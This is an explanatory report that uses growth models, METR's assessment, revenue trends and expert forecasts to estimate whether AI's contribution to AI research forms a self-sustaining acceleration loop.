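| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers would require labour to rise only about threefold with equal weights. Cotra says the true gain could be substantially more or less than ten. Ten is close to the staff's own estimate of twelve, which is encouraging, but such estimates are unreliable, so the agreement is only limited confirmation.

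### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A tenfold gain in labour would be remarkable, but it does not tell us whether the next gain will be larger. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating when companies add no chips or staff. It multiplies three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

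They measure capability in points on the Epoch index, and estimate the three numbers as follows.

- **Return to research: about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with 1% more efficiency.
- **Response of capability to efficiency: about 6.5.** A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and a doubling adds about 4.5.
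- **Response of research effort to capability: unknown.** For the product to exceed 1, this number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point must therefore bring about 15% more research effort.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the missing number, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent and the benefit to engineers was close to zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model at that time. If AI made staff four times as productive over those 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

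At that strength, the loop fades out. If efficiency doubles, capability rises by 4.5 points, which raises research effort by a little under 50%. That extra effort eventually raises efficiency by a further amount just under 50%, and the gain after that is smaller still.

(The product is not quite the same as the feedback strength in the growth model, which also includes the direct effect of existing ideas on finding new ones. With β = 0.5, a product of 0.6 corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.8. Both reach 1 at the same point.)

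The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. But the newer staff estimates do not clearly support a rising response. They rose from four to twelve in about seven months. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have gained about 17 points in that time, so productivity rose by only about 7% per point. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different groups of staff.

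### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2. A product of 0.6 would only have to rise by a factor of 1.7 to reach 1.

Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, so the disagreement is about its inputs. Two corrections that Cunningham and colleagues themselves mention are enough to bring their result into Naam's range. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and they note that labour is only part of research, so a gain in staff productivity produces a smaller gain in total effort.

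| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Labour's weight in research | Extra research effort per point | Product | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 9% | 0.59 | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.29 | 3.4 times |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.14 | 7 times |
| 1.4 times | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.07 | 14 times |

Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, partly because companies run so many coding agents, the return to research would be below 1 and the product would be even lower.

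Naam wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, and one of his arguments was that there were no signs of acceleration. Davidson considers METR's finding evidence for a stronger feedback loop. He thinks a moderate rise in capability has brought a much larger gain in research labour than he expected. He also argues that the finding rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless, because progress sped up even though compute did not grow any faster. Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role in the speed-up have to explain it some other way, for example by accepting that ordinary research effort brings more progress than they thought.

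All these calculations hold chips and staff fixed. But better models earn money that companies can spend on both, which creates a larger feedback loop. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company grew faster than before.

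### Twice as fast or faster and faster

The consequences of a doubling in speed can depend heavily on what happens next. Suppose AI quadruples a laboratory's research effort once and then becomes no more useful, while effort from other sources keeps tripling each year. The laboratory speeds up at first, then returns to its old pace as the easier ideas run out. If the return to research is 1, efficiency ends up four times as high as it would have been, which is about 15 months of extra progress at the old pace of threefold a year.

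If each new model makes AI more useful, the higher pace can last. When the product P is below 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of P%, then P²%, and so on. These gains add up to 1/(1 − P)%, the formula that also gives the number of ideas in Turing's comparison. As long as companies keep adding chips and staff at the usual rate, progress settles at 1/(1 − P) times the pace it would have without this feedback.

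| Product P | Settled pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as fast |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.9 | 10 times as fast |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

METR's doubling would therefore fit a product of about 0.5, or 0.4 if AI caused only 80% of it. That would make the loop stronger than Naam estimated but still well below the threshold. However, the pace may not have settled. The doubling overstates the loop's strength if Anthropic is in a temporary burst, and understates it if the benefits of its newest models have yet to arrive.

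Self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if the company stopped adding chips and staff. No company is likely to test this, so the evidence will have to come from the trend. If the growth of Anthropic's index slows from 29 points a year towards 16, the acceleration of 2026 was temporary. If growth stays at 29, that would be consistent with a feedback loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If growth keeps rising, the loop could be above the threshold, or it could be below it but still getting stronger as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

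### Expectations for 2027

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

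In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even then, a product below 1 would mean faster progress without runaway acceleration. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress does not keep accelerating, and thinks the evidence does not yet settle whether it will.

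Naam also expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though they expect it first in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics.

Cost could slow AI research before ideas run out. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, unless models become able to do the same work with fewer tokens.

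Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and says he could be the next to do so.
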